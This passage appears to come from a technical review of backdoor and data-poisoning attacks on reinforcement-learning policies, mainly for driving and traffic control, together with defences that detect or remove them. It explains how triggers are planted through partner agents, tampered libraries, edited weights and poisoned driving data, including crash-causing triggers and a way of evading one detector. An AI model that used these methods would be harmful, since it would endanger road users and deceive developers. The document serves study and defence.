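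The paper describes this as 3 per cent data corruption, which understates the interference. In the published algorithm, the partner has a 3 per cent chance of starting a four-step trigger at each ordinary step, so roughly one step in ten belongs to a trigger, not counting any deliberate losing. The damage in operation also depended on heavy use of the trigger. In the Boxing test, the victim's average return fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when its opponent spent 30 per cent of the time on trigger actions, but only to 67.9 at 10 per cent.

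Liu and colleagues say a defender would struggle to tell poisoned training from clean training, but in one set of Pong tests, the poisoned policy's benign return was 15.3, compared with 18.9 for a clean policy. Their table of training statistics uses a trigger probability of only 1 per cent, yet the average game of Surround still lasted 1,837 steps instead of 1,241.

### Other ways to use a second agent

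Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, had already used an opponent's behaviour as a trigger. They point out that an attacker can drive a car into view of another car's camera but cannot make a landmark disappear. Their attacker, however, trains the whole victim policy and supplies it to a customer. To build it, the attacker trains one policy to win and another to fail quickly, then records games in which the victim switches from winning to failing when its opponent performs the trigger. The attacker then trains a single network with memory to imitate both behaviours.

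In four games between simulated robots, the trigger lowered the victim's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. The largest drop was in a race between humanoid robots, where the victim's win rate fell from 47.1 to 9.9 per cent. Its opponent also won less often, with a win rate that fell from 52.2 to 20.8 per cent, because most games ended in a tie. In Boxing, Liu and colleagues measured a success rate of 93.6 per cent for BACKDOORL, only slightly higher than SCAB's 91.3 per cent, although BACKDOORL had full control of the victim's training.

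An attacker can also use a partner agent to teach the victim a target policy without any trigger. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who changes only the partner's behaviour during training. The victim learns the best response to that behaviour, so the attacker tries to make the target policy the best response while keeping the partner close to its normal behaviour.

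One of their examples can be restated as a traffic problem. Two cars meet on a narrow road, and each can pull to its left or its right. The learning car earns 1 if both choose the same side, 0 if they choose different sides, and r if it waits. The attacker controls the other car and wants the learning car to wait. If the other car chooses sides at random with equal probability, pulling over earns 0.5 on average, so waiting is best whenever r is above 0.5. If r is 0.4, no behaviour of the other car can make waiting the best choice, because at least one side will always earn 0.5 or more on average. An attacker who controlled the rewards could raise r above 1, which would make waiting best whatever the other car did.

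Mohammadi and colleagues proved that deciding whether such an attack is possible is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Their algorithms still found attacks in several small tasks. In one, the attacker controlled customer demand and taught a warehouse manager a chosen restocking rule. The less influence the attacker had over the partner, the harder the target policy was to teach, and some searches found no solution.

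### What a partner agent would be in traffic

In multi-vehicle training, the equivalent of a malicious partner would be another learned driver in the simulator. DriveRL's traffic gives such an attacker little opportunity, because its replayed cars cannot respond to the policy and its other cars follow a short formula that an engineer can check. SCAB could become possible if a developer filled the simulator with a supplier's learned drivers or trained several companies' policies together.

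A supplied car might tap its brakes twice as a trigger, then open a gap if the victim changed lane. Rewarding the victim would be harder than in Boxing, because one driver's loss is not automatically another's gain. DriveRL's reward also penalises a collision far more than it rewards a good step, so a partner could punish more strongly than it could reward. Liu and colleagues tested a punishment-based attack in which a teammate in Volleyball Pong played badly whenever the victim ignored the trigger, and it succeeded 41.7 per cent of the time. But a car that repeatedly caused collisions in a driving simulator would probably attract attention.

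None of the three studies tested vehicles in traffic. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks Against Offline RL Agents* (Chen et al., 2025) did use other vehicles' movements as triggers, but the driving policies it attacked learned offline, so those vehicles could not react to the victim during training.

### A backdoor in a software component

Most developers build their training programs from existing libraries. One common component is the rollout buffer, which stores observations, actions and rewards until the learning algorithm uses them. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, replaced this component with a malicious version in an attack called TrojanentRL. The tampered buffer works normally except in about one record in 4,000, where the observation contains a white patch in the corner and the buffer changes the reward to favour the target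 action.

The attacker does not need to log in to the developer's machines. The backdoor also returns if the developer trains a new policy from scratch with the same library, even with a different network design. Vyas and colleagues conclude that TrojanentRL resists every defence based on retraining, but this assumes that the defender keeps using the tampered library. Retraining with a clean copy should remove the backdoor.

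### Editing the finished weights

InfrectroRL, the second attack from Vyas and colleagues, requires no training and no training data. The attacker edits some of the weights in a finished policy and passes the altered policy on, for example by uploading it to a public repository under a similar name.

The edit creates a path through the network, with one neuron in each layer. The first neuron ignores every pixel outside the trigger area. With two trigger pixels p₁ and p₂, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), its output could be

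max(0, 3p₁ − 2p₂ − 2.9).

These weights are invented, but the method is the same. The attacker makes a pixel white if its weight is positive and black otherwise. Here the trigger is p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, which gives an output of 0.1. If p₁ drops to 0.96, the output is zero. Each later neuron on the path amplifies the signal. Three tenfold amplifications would turn 0.1 into 100, enough to outweigh the network's other signals and select the target action.

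Without the trigger, the path is silent, and the policy behaves like the original network with those few neurons removed. Vyas and colleagues proved a limit on how much return this can cost:

loss ≤ 2r_max [γδ/(1 − γ)² + B/(σ(1 − γ))]

Here r_max is the largest reward for one step, δ measures how differently the environment's states follow one another under the two policies, B measures the strength of the removed connections, and σ is the normal randomness of the policy's actions. The limit is loose. With γ = 0.99 and no negative rewards, the return cannot exceed 100r_max, so the formula is informative only if B is less than half of σ, even when δ is zero. The proof also covers only simple, fully connected networks, but policies that play Atari games from images normally use convolutional ones.

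The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. Vyas and colleagues tested both attacks on six Atari games and compared them with TrojDRL, the early reward attack. "Score kept" is the poisoned policy's score without the trigger, as a percentage of a clean policy's score.

| Game | TrojDRL success | TrojanentRL success | TrojanentRL score kept | InfrectroRL success | InfrectroRL score kept |
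|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 98.9% | 97.2% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Breakout | 26.9% | 29.9% | 97.8% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Q\*bert | 32.9% | 31.3% | 89.5% | 100% | 85.2% |
| Space Invaders | 26.8% | 23.5% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Seaquest | 99.5% | 96.7% | 75.8% | 100% | 87.3% |
| Beam Rider | 100% | 100% | 91.3% | 100% | 94.4% |

TrojanentRL's success rates closely follow TrojDRL's, as expected of two attacks that change rewards in similar ways from different places. Its 29.9 per cent in Breakout is only slightly above the 25 per cent that a random policy would reach with the game's usual four actions. Agents compromised by InfrectroRL took the target action almost every time in all six games. They also lost about an eighth of the normal score in Seaquest and a seventh in Q\*bert, which a buyer who knew the original scores might notice.

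InfrectroRL's precise trigger could make the attack less reliable outside a game. Changing light would alter the pixel values in a car's camera image, so the first neuron might never fire unless the attacker could also alter the digital image. Vyas and colleagues did not test the attack with a physical camera.

### A related attack on image classifiers

*VillainNet* (Oygenblik and Vemulapalli, 2025) attacked another kind of supplied model, a "SuperNet", which is a large network containing many smaller ones. A device switches between these subnetworks depending on how much speed or accuracy it needs. The attacker hides the backdoor in a chosen subnetwork, so a test of the others may miss it. On two image datasets, one of traffic signs, the attack succeeded about 99 per cent of the time, and a defender had to test 66 subnetworks on average to find the backdoor.

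In announcing the research, Georgia Tech claimed that the attack would give hackers control of a self-driving vehicle. The reported experiments support a narrower claim, because they involved supervised image classifiers, which learn from labelled examples, and no vehicle or driving policy.

### How realistic is the attacker's access?

Vyas and colleagues argue that earlier backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning are impractical because the attacker must break into a secure training pipeline, understand private code and tamper with it unnoticed. Liu and colleagues make a similar objection and add that anyone with that much access would not need a backdoor. The last claim is doubtful for an insider, because an employee might have access to the training machines for only a few months, while a backdoor could keep working in vehicles long after the employee left.

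The table shows what each attacker controlled in the experiments. It includes Daze, the simulator attack that works without access to the rewards.

| Attack | Supplier or position | Control during training | Needed in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAB | Partner policy | The partner's actions | An opponent that performs the trigger |
| BACKDOORL | Finished policy | Everything | An opponent that performs the trigger |
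| Implicit poisoning | Partner policy | The partner's actions | Nothing |
| TrojanentRL | Software library | Stored observations and rewards | The trigger in the image |
| InfrectroRL | Finished weights | Nothing | The trigger in the image |
| Daze | Simulator | Observations and the effects of actions | The trigger in view |

TrojanentRL weakens Vyas and colleagues' argument that earlier attacks are impractical. Its rollout buffer changes the same kinds of data as TrojDRL, so the attacker's code has much the same access and differs only in how it gets that access. A rollout buffer could probably implement SleeperNets too, since that attack alters the records of finished episodes. If a malicious library is a realistic threat, some of these earlier attacks are realistic as well.

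There is good evidence that malicious libraries reach developers. Vyas and colleagues cite torchtriton, a malicious package that people received when they installed test versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. It is less certain that a tampered buffer would go unnoticed. Vyas and colleagues say developers seldom inspect the buffer, but the paper they cite for this introduces Mamba, a neural network design, and is not a study of how developers review code.

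SCAB assumes weaker access than TrojanentRL, but its experiments still helped the attacker. Both players could see the whole game, so the partner could observe almost every move the victim made. The attacker could also practise in the same game beforehand, and knew that its own losses were the victim's gains. A car in traffic sees only part of the scene and doesn't know how another company rewards its policy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the partner also has to track its own reward and switch between behaviours, which takes more than an ordinary neural network. A developer who accepted only a weight file and ran it with in-house code would block the attack in its present form.

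InfrectroRL requires the least of an attacker during training, but someone still has to install the edited file. A developer who checked the original publisher's digital signature would detect the change. An attack through a public repository would also fail against DriveRL because it starts from random weights, although an insider could still edit the finished file.

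## What has been shown in driving and traffic control

Researchers have tested most of these attacks on games and simulated robots, and only a few on traffic tasks. In the two most detailed driving experiments, the trigger is the way other vehicles move.

### A car that smooths traffic

Dense traffic can form stop-and-go waves even when nothing blocks the road. One driver slows slightly, the next reacts late and brakes harder, and so on until cars further back stop. Field experiments have shown that a single automated car can remove these waves by controlling its own speed. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) planted a backdoor in a learned controller for such a car.

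They simulated 21 vehicles on a one-lane ring road 230 metres long, using the traffic simulator SUMO. The simulated human drivers followed the Intelligent Driver Model, which also moves some of the traffic in DriveRL's training. The automated car observed its own speed and position and those of the car ahead, and chose its acceleration. Its reward was higher when all the vehicles drove close to a desired speed and changed speed little. The clean controller removed the waves in about 50 seconds and left the traffic moving at roughly 3.8 metres per second, or 14 kilometres an hour.

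The attacker is a dishonest supplier who already has a working controller. The supplier collects 80,000 ordinary observations with the controller's normal actions, adds 800 observations paired with a harmful acceleration, and retrains the controller on the mixture. The poisoning rate is about 1 per cent, and the supplier falsifies actions rather than rewards.

The trigger is a combination of the automated car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them. The attacker drives the car ahead and slows down until these values match the trigger. Wang and colleagues tested one backdoor that causes congestion and another that causes a crash. The table shows the centre of each trigger range, the action the attacker wanted, and what the clean controller did when tested in the same situation.

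| | Congestion | Crash |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 3.94 m/s | 4.02 m/s |
| Speed of the car ahead | 3.35 m/s | 1.99 m/s |
| Distance to the car ahead | 12.31 m | 2.36 m |
| Target action | Brake hard, then accelerate | Accelerate at 0.66 m/s² |
| Clean controller | Accelerates at 0.18 m/s² | Brakes at 2.98 m/s² |

In the congestion test, the car ahead slowed to 3.64 m/s. The automated car braked at 2.1 m/s² and accelerated again five seconds later. About 20 seconds after that, stop-and-go waves had returned, and some vehicles came to a standstill. An attacker may gain little from this, because a driver in front of the automated car could start a wave just by braking. With the backdoor, however, a small, innocent-looking change of speed is enough, and the automated car appears to be at fault.

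Wang and colleagues call the crash version an "insurance attack", because in many countries the driver behind is liable for a rear-end collision. In one run, the automated car was travelling at 3.99 metres per second, 2.17 metres behind a car travelling at 2.23 metres per second. The automated car accelerated and hit the car in front a second later. At a constant speed it would have closed the gap in about 1.2 seconds, so the backdoor mainly had to stop it from braking. The attack succeeded from all 20 random starting conditions the researchers tried.

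Wang and colleagues repeated the crash attack on a two-lane ring with 21 vehicles in each lane, where the automated car also changes lanes to calm the traffic. The backdoored car accelerated at only 0.09 m/s² when triggered but still crashed, while the clean controller braked. The collision blocked one lane and set off traffic waves in the other. They did not report a congestion attack on two lanes, although their conclusion describes both crashes and congestion on both circuits.

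Without the trigger, the backdoored controller earned an average total reward of 468.198, 0.2 per cent less than the clean controller's 469.210. Two detection methods from image classification also failed to separate the 800 false samples from the genuine ones. One looked for outliers in the network's internal representation of the data. The other sorted the network's internal activity into two groups and measured how cleanly they separated, on the assumption that poisoned data would split more cleanly. This second method gave scores of 0.75 for poisoned data and 0.74 for genuine data. The genuine data already formed two distinct groups, perhaps for speeding up and slowing down, so the test had little chance of detecting false samples that added only 1 per cent to the data.

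These triggers are hard to detect because they resemble ordinary traffic. A car driving at 4 metres per second behind a slightly slower one is less conspicuous than an odd patch in an image. Wang and colleagues selected their triggers for this resemblance, measuring how far each lay from the average of the genuine data while accounting for how speeds and gaps vary together. The centre of each trigger range lay well inside the limit that contained 99 per cent of genuine samples.

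They also derived a bound on the number of samples an attacker needs to describe a trigger range accurately. For a traffic quantity whose values span a width w, an expected error of at most e/2 requires

N ≥ (4√π w/e)⁵

samples. The bound doesn't depend on the number of lanes or the size of the controller, so a more complicated road would not by itself force the attacker to collect more. But it is extremely loose. With e set to a tenth of the width, it asks for about 1.8 billion samples, and the experiments worked with 800. It also covers only the description of the trigger, not whether a network will learn to respond to it.

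Learned controllers have since smoothed traffic on a real highway in the Nashville trial, so the task is realistic. The simulation used to test the backdoor was much simpler. Every driver followed one formula, the sensors made no errors, and traffic moved at cycling speed. A backdoor for motorway traffic would need different trigger values, and sensor noise could make an exact combination of speed and distance harder to produce.

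### Other cars' movements as the trigger

Chen and colleagues attacked a more general driving task. In the MetaDrive simulator, a car must reach a destination without crashing, on maps that include junctions and roundabouts. The policy controls steering and throttle based on a prepared list of numbers that describe the car's own motion, directions to the next points on its route, and distances to nearby objects. Chen and colleagues call this end-to-end driving, although that term usually means that a network works directly from raw sensor data.

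The policy learns offline from recorded trajectories. The attacker can add trajectories to this dataset and change the actions and rewards in them, but doesn't know which learning algorithm the developer will use. Chen and colleagues compare this attacker to a dishonest annotation company, noting that well-known driving datasets such as nuScenes relied on outside firms for their labels. The comparison is only partly convincing, because annotators usually mark objects in recordings, while this attacker has to contribute whole drives and set the reward for each step.

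The attacker must also specify the trigger precisely enough to produce many examples of it. "Two cars pass the victim at the same time, one on each side" is clear to a person, but a program needs to know where each car should be and when. Chen and colleagues write this in temporal logic, a formal language for stating when events must happen. It has an operator F for "at some moment in this interval" and an operator G for "throughout this interval". The trigger with two passing cars has the form

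F[t₁, t₂](car A is in region A) and F[t₁, t₂](car B is in region B).

Software can then score how well a pair of trajectories satisfies the statement. For example, the statement might require each car to be between 48 and 52 metres along the road at some moment in the interval. If car A gets only as far as 49 metres, it is 1 metre inside the nearer edge and scores +1. If car B gets only as far as 40 metres, it is 8 metres short and scores −8. The pair receives the lower score, and because −8 is negative, this pair is not the trigger.

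To generate the trajectories, the attacker places cars in the lanes on either side of the victim and lets simple rule-based drivers control them. If the score is not positive, a program randomly changes the cars' starting positions and speeds and tries again. Once it finds a match, the attacker records the drive, replaces the victim's action with the target action, and sets the reward to half the maximum final reward.

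### Why the attacker adds near misses

A policy trained only on these poisoned drives and ordinary ones learns too broad a rule. On the easy map, every trip failed when traffic resembled the two-car trigger without matching it, and a single passing car could be enough to cause a failure. Such a policy would drive dangerously in ordinary traffic, so its developer would soon notice the problem.

Chen and colleagues therefore add "near misses" to the dataset. In these drives, other cars do something similar to the trigger and the victim continues to drive correctly, so the policy has to learn to tell the two patterns apart. With these examples, no trips with non-matching traffic failed on the easy map, and total reward in that traffic rose from 8.64 to 368.31.

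The program selects near misses only from drives that score below −15, so the closest misses, with scores between −15 and 0, are included in neither the near misses nor the poisoned drives. The test for false alarms used the same kind of traffic as the added examples, so it doesn't show how the policy reacts to two cars that pass almost together. When the researchers raised the limit to −10 in another test, which admitted closer misses, the two-car trigger caused 91 per cent of trips to fail instead of all of them. The attacker also has to add as many near misses as poisoned drives, so a stated poisoning rate of 10 per cent understates the data required.

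### Results in MetaDrive

The table shows the results on the easy map at that poisoning rate, with a sudden left turn as the target action. A clean policy earned a total reward of 388.06 and completed every trip. Each figure is an average over 100 trips.

| Trigger | Reward without trigger | Reward with trigger | Failed trips with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars pass together | 368.25 | 8.23 | 100% |
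| One car passes, another overtakes | 359.65 | 15.39 | 100% |
| One car brakes, another overtakes | 385.25 | 130.98 | 90% |

The reward is mainly the distance covered, minus 5 for a collision and 10 for leaving the road. A total of 8.23 therefore suggests the car typically travelled less than 20 metres before the trip ended. Without the trigger, all three poisoned policies completed every trip. More complicated triggers were harder to teach, and adding attacking cars also lowered the success rate at the same poisoning rate.

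Chen and colleagues measure failed trips rather than how often the car took the target action, and they do not report how a clean policy handles the same manoeuvres. Some trips might fail even without a backdoor because two cars pass closely. The near-miss test makes this unlikely to explain most failures, since the poisoned policy handled similar traffic without trouble.

The experiments also cover medium and hard maps, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about which results belong to which map. For the easy map, the tables differ only slightly, with two giving the reward for the two-car trigger as 7.01 instead of 8.23.

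The attack worked to varying degrees with other learning methods. BCQ, another offline algorithm, failed in 69 per cent of trips on the easy map when the trigger appeared. Plain imitation of the recorded drives failed in 90 per cent, but the policy's normal reward also fell from 210.52 to 95.34, which a developer would notice. Chen and colleagues also tested two methods designed for safer driving. One imitates only recorded drives with few dangerous events, but it still acquired the backdoor because the poisoned drives counted as safe. The other, CDT, failed in 73 per cent of triggered trips, and its reward with the trigger was much higher, at 144.67.

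### Two defences during training

Chen and colleagues then tried two defences to stop the backdoor from forming. Trajectory smoothing averages the recorded actions over three neighbouring steps, which weakens any sudden harmful command. DP-SGD limits how much the training data can change the network in one update and adds random noise.

Smoothing worked well against sudden braking. On the easy map, failed trips fell from 100 to 21 per cent, and the reward with the trigger rose from 34.98 to 318.93. Every trip still failed against the sudden left turn, although the reward rose to 66.86. Chen and colleagues suggest that a turn combines steering with speed in a way that smoothing does not undo. Another possible reason is that a weaker swerve can still take a car off the road, while weaker braking only slows it down. Their comparison gives results only with the trigger, so it is unclear whether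 smoothing makes normal driving worse.

DP-SGD did not help with either action, and every triggered trip still failed. According to Chen and colleagues, the poisoned drives did not produce the unusually large updates that DP-SGD suppresses. The poisoning rate probably mattered too, because limiting the influence of individual records does little when an attacker has supplied a tenth of the dataset.

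### How often the trigger occurs by chance

Chen and colleagues searched for their triggers in NGSIM, a set of vehicle trajectories recorded on American roads in 2005 and 2006. One trigger, two cars passing a third at the same time, occurred in 0.130 per cent of passing events. The figures for the other two triggers were 0.100 and 0.065 per cent. The researchers also used the number of passing events as the total for these two, which they acknowledge is only an approximation.

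They conclude that the triggers are uncommon in daily driving. That is true for a single car, but a fleet would encounter them regularly. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 were passed ten times a day, the two-car pattern would occur about 13 times a day across the fleet. Not every occurrence would match the trained trigger closely enough to activate the backdoor, but a few unexplained left turns would lead to an investigation. A backdoor triggered by natural traffic is easy to activate on a public road, which also makes it more likely to be discovered.

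### A patch that only the camera can see

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* tested DGBA, the attack with printed triggers, on a TurtleBot3 robot that has to reach a goal indoors without hitting obstacles. The robot's policy receives a camera image and 36 distance readings from a lidar, a laser scanner. The trigger is a patch on the floor that covers about 4 per cent of the image and does not change the lidar readings.

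The backdoor is harder to activate because the policy bases its decision on both the image and the distances, which change as the robot moves. A patch that works beside a wall may fail in the middle of a room. The researchers, from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, therefore trained the policy on many patches from an image generator and varied their size, brightness and contrast. They added patches only at the 5 per cent of training steps where the outcome differed most from the critic's prediction, because those steps influence learning most. For the real test, they printed one of the patches.

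They trained the policies in a simulator and then ran them on the physical robot. The table gives the results for policies trained with PPO.

| Attack | Reached the goal without the patch | Took the target action with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% |

SleeperNets reached 100 per cent success in the Highway Merge simulation but had the lowest success rate here, so high success in a simulator is evidently a poor guide to success on a robot with several sensors. When a single fixed patch replaced the generator, DGBA's success rate fell to 43.4 per cent. The researchers attribute this to the loss of variety, but the generator had also learned which patches influenced the policy most, and the test does not separate the two effects.

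Some of DGBA's advantage over TrojDRL and SleeperNets may come from its greater access to the training process. The researchers describe an attacker who can only add patches to a small share of the training data. In their algorithm, however, the attacker also adds a separate training objective that pushes the policy directly towards the target action, and uses the policy network to improve the patches. This requires control over the training program, whereas TrojDRL and SleeperNets normally work by changing rewards.

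One of the target actions was to drive straight at an obstacle. The researchers' photographs show the robot doing this and crashing, although nobody had interfered with its lidar. An uncompromised second sensor therefore does not guarantee protection if a single network determines how much weight it gets. The researchers do not report a separate success rate for this action or the number of trials behind their percentages. The robot's top speed was 0.22 metres per second and the obstacles did not move, so the conditions in this experiment, like those in the Daze test with two robots at a crossing, were far from those of road traffic.

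### Traffic signals

Most published attacks on learned traffic signals appear to target an already trained controller or do not clearly involve training. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) reviews seven earlier attacks and adds one that sends false vehicle counts to a controller that has stopped learning. Four of the seven also feed false inputs to a controller, through altered observations, colluding vehicles, invented vehicles or falsified reports. The falsified-report attack targeted a system that does not use reinforcement learning.

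Saleh and colleagues describe the other three as attacks on the learning signal. Only one, published by Ren, Zhang and colleagues in 2024, changes the reward. A trained policy does not use the reward to choose actions, so this attack can work only while the controller is still learning. It is the closest match in the review to the reward poisoning in the invented signal example. The remaining two alter the controller's observations or inject false vehicle trajectories, which could affect it during or after training. None of the eight attacks plants a backdoor.

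The distinction would matter less for a signal that kept learning after installation, because false reports would then become training data. They could also corrupt the reward. In the simulation by Saleh and colleagues, the program calculates rewards from the true queues. A controller on a street has no access to the true queues and would have to estimate them from its detectors or from vehicle reports. A false count could then add a nonexistent queue to the signal's observations and also penalize the signal for it.

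### Poisoned traffic data

Controllers may also depend on other learned models, such as those that estimate queues or predict what nearby drivers will do. Companies often train these models on data from phones and vehicles, and anyone who contributes data can falsify it. A poisoned model could cause a controller to make bad decisions even if the controller's own training was clean.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, studied an attacker who wants to turn a model into a particular false version of itself. (ITS stands for intelligent transportation systems.) Their example is a classifier that predicts whether a car will change lanes, based on its sideways speed and its distance to the car ahead. The classifier was trained on NGSIM data, uses no reinforcement learning and does not control a vehicle.

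In each round, the attacker estimates which single data point most influences the trained model, moves it slightly in the direction that most helps the attack, and retrains the model. Earlier attacks calculated that direction with ordinary derivatives, which may not exist when a model has to obey constraints such as a maximum green time. Similarly, the function |x| has no derivative at zero, because its slope is −1 on one side and +1 on the other. The new method instead uses a separate slope for each direction.

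The original classifier gave sideways speed a weight of −7.64 and distance a weight of −13.34. After small changes to four data points, the two weights were about equal and the boundary between "change" and "no change" had shifted noticeably. An attack based on ordinary derivatives stopped before the weights became equal. Wang and colleagues also prove that their method reaches any attainable target under certain conditions. One condition is that the model has a single best solution, which neural networks often do not have. The attacker also needs to know the model and all the training data. The experiment demonstrated control over the classifier but did not measure how a vehicle or signal relying on it would behave.

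### Coverage by transport mode

Nearly all of this evidence concerns road traffic, and most of it comes from simulated cars. The physical tests used small indoor robots, and none of these experiments put a poisoned policy in control of a full-size vehicle. There is less evidence on poisoned training for traffic signals than the number of published attacks suggests.

None of the experiments described here involved a train, a ship or an aircraft. The nearest is Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft game in which researchers changed the wind to teach a policy to hover. Studies of these other modes may exist, and their absence here is no reason to think that the controllers are safer. False rewards would affect a policy for train speeds in the same way as one for road traffic. The triggers would probably differ, because an attacker cannot easily bring a second train alongside the first. A ship or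 aircraft that relies on position reports from other traffic might receive a trigger by radio.

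## Detecting a backdoor in a trained policy or during operation

A developer who buys a finished policy, or suspects tampering with its training, usually knows neither the trigger nor the target action, so detection methods look for side effects. A trigger may make the policy fail, add something unusual to its observations, or change its network activity or action probabilities. Some methods examine the policy before deployment, and others monitor it in operation.

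### Training an opponent to find the trigger

*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) searches for the kind of backdoor that BACKDOORL plants, in which an opponent's movements make the victim fail. The defender must be able to run the suspect policy in a simulator of the game that includes its rewards, but does not need the policy's weights or training data.

The defender freezes the suspect policy and trains an opponent against it. The opponent's reward is the negative of the suspect's reward, so it learns the movements that lower that reward the most. In each practice run, the opponent acts for 10 steps (40 in a game between four-legged robots) and then stands still for 50 while the program adds up the suspect's losses. The pause gives a robot whose backdoor has been triggered time to fall over.

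To decide how large a loss is suspicious, the defender first runs the suspect 500 times against an opponent that does nothing. The threshold is

T = m + 4 × 1.4826 × MAD

where m is the median loss and MAD is the median distance of the losses from m. If m were 10 and MAD were 2, any loss of 21.9 or more would count as a sign of a trigger. In games between humanoid robots, the sign was simply that the suspect fell.

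Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean policies for each type of robot and game, and classified every one correctly. But a single search for a trigger often failed. The lowest success rates within 2,000 rounds of training were 11.6 per cent for four-legged robots and 36.6 per cent for humanoids, so the defender has to repeat the search from different random starts. At a success rate of 11.6 per cent, 25 independent searches would give a 95 per cent chance of finding a trigger. A search of 2,500 rounds took about six hours.

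The defender can then repair the policy, but this does require its weights. A program replaces the suspect policy's actions in the harmful runs with better ones, and the policy learns to imitate both these corrected runs and normal ones. The repaired policies won at least 3 per cent more often than policies repaired by an earlier retraining method.

An attacker who knows about PolicyCleanse can evade it by making the policy fail more slowly. Guo and colleagues built such backdoors for all four games, adjusting the speed of failure until the search found nothing. The slower backdoors were over 19.6 per cent less effective and took 14 to 59 per cent longer to make the robot fail. Guo and colleagues consider them impractical, partly because a person would have more time to intervene. This argument is less convincing for a traffic signal, where a backdoor that added a few seconds of delay to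 every cycle would do its damage slowly and people might mistake the delay for ordinary congestion.

### Searching by planning

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trained opponent with a tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to look several moves ahead. The defender again needs a simulator and a measure of failure, but not clean data or access to the policy's internals.

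The search tries an opponent action, simulates the suspect's response, and continues from the resulting state. It updates the value of each opponent action by

Q(s, a) ← −r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the suspect's reward. This is the Bellman equation with the reward reversed, so a high value marks a sequence of actions that costs the suspect a lot. Because the robots' movements are continuous, the program cannot try them all. It sometimes picks a new action at random. Otherwise, it picks one from the region that lies closer to the best action so far than to any other action it has tried. This concentrates the search around promising movements. The program then replays the worst sequences to confirm that they reliably cause a failure.

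The table gives the share of searches that found at least one working trigger. Each search could use up to 1,000 episodes.

| Task | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robots racing | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid robots racing | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Mobile network, backdoor responds almost always | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Mobile network, backdoor responds sometimes | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
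| Mobile network, backdoor responds rarely | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in clean policies. Its advantage was greatest when the backdoor was least responsive, which is when a defender most needs help. In the four-legged robot task, even random movements set off the backdoor in more than half the searches, so the task was a weak test of any method.

These searches can work because a network usually responds to many sequences that resemble the trigger it learned, and the search only has to find one of them. With nine possible actions per step, there are about 7 × 10²³ possible 25-step sequences, too many to try one by one. Guo and colleagues found that the movements PolicyCleanse discovered looked close to the real trigger in several games, without matching it exactly, and had a similar effect. An attacker could probably make the search harder by training the network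 to respond to a more specific trigger. The MetaDrive attack in the previous section did this by adding examples that nearly matched the trigger to the training data, and neither search method was tested against a backdoor trained in that way.

Chen, Chin and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers and recommend repeating it with different random starts. By default, the search looks for lost reward, so it would miss a target action that barely reduces reward unless the defender had anticipated the harm and set the search to look for it.

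### Reconstructing the trigger and retraining the policy

Two other methods estimate what the trigger looks like, then retrain the policy to ignore it. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) does this for a finished policy. The defender needs the policy's weights and a clean environment, but doesn't need to know the attack or have access to the original training.

*SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) identifies the trigger with explanation techniques, which estimate what led the policy to choose its actions, and then retrains the policy. Yuan and colleagues prove that this improves a backdoored policy's performance in a poisoned environment, and they limit how much its performance in a clean one can change. The defender needs the policy's weights but no clean data. Chen, Chin and colleagues describe SHINE as designed for poisoned environments, so it would best suit a developer who can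 reproduce the suspicious behaviour.

In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared BIRD and SHINE with their own method on Atari games. In Breakout, the trigger cut the policy's average score from 445 to 33. BIRD raised it to 404 and SHINE to 571. SHINE probably exceeded the original score because retraining also made the policy a better player, as its score without the trigger rose to 506. For four games, BIRD took 1.3 hours in total and SHINE took 6.8 hours.

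These figures come from a competing research team, and SHINE's results may be hard to reproduce. Chen, Chin and colleagues could not match its published performance on Atari games, even with the official code and advice from its first author.

### Projecting observations onto clean directions

In 2022, Bharti, Zhang, Singla and Zhu proposed a defence that cleans each observation before the policy receives it. It requires a set of clean observations, but no access to the policy's weights and no retraining.

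Suppose two detectors on the same lane of a signalled crossing always report the same number of cars. On a graph of one count against the other, every clean observation lies on a diagonal line. The defence keeps the part of an observation that lies along this line and discards the rest. If seven cars are waiting and a trigger changes the counts from (7, 7) to (11, 3), projecting them onto the line restores (7, 7) and removes the trigger.

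With more inputs, the defender calculates the covariance matrix of the clean observations, which records how the inputs vary together. The matrix's eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the clean data vary along them. The defender keeps the first d directions and replaces each observation s with

ŝ = Σᵢ uᵢ(uᵢ · s), for i = 1 to d.

*Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) calls the space spanned by these directions the "safe subspace". In the example with two detectors, d is 1 and u₁ is (1, 1)/√2.

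The guarantee holds only if the trigger lies entirely in the discarded directions. If a trigger raised one count from 7 to 11 and left the other at 7, projection would change the observation to (9, 9), so half of the false increase would remain in each count. A trigger that set both counts to 99 would pass through unchanged, because (99, 99) lies on the diagonal. The method checks the direction of an observation but not its size, so the developer would also need a range check.

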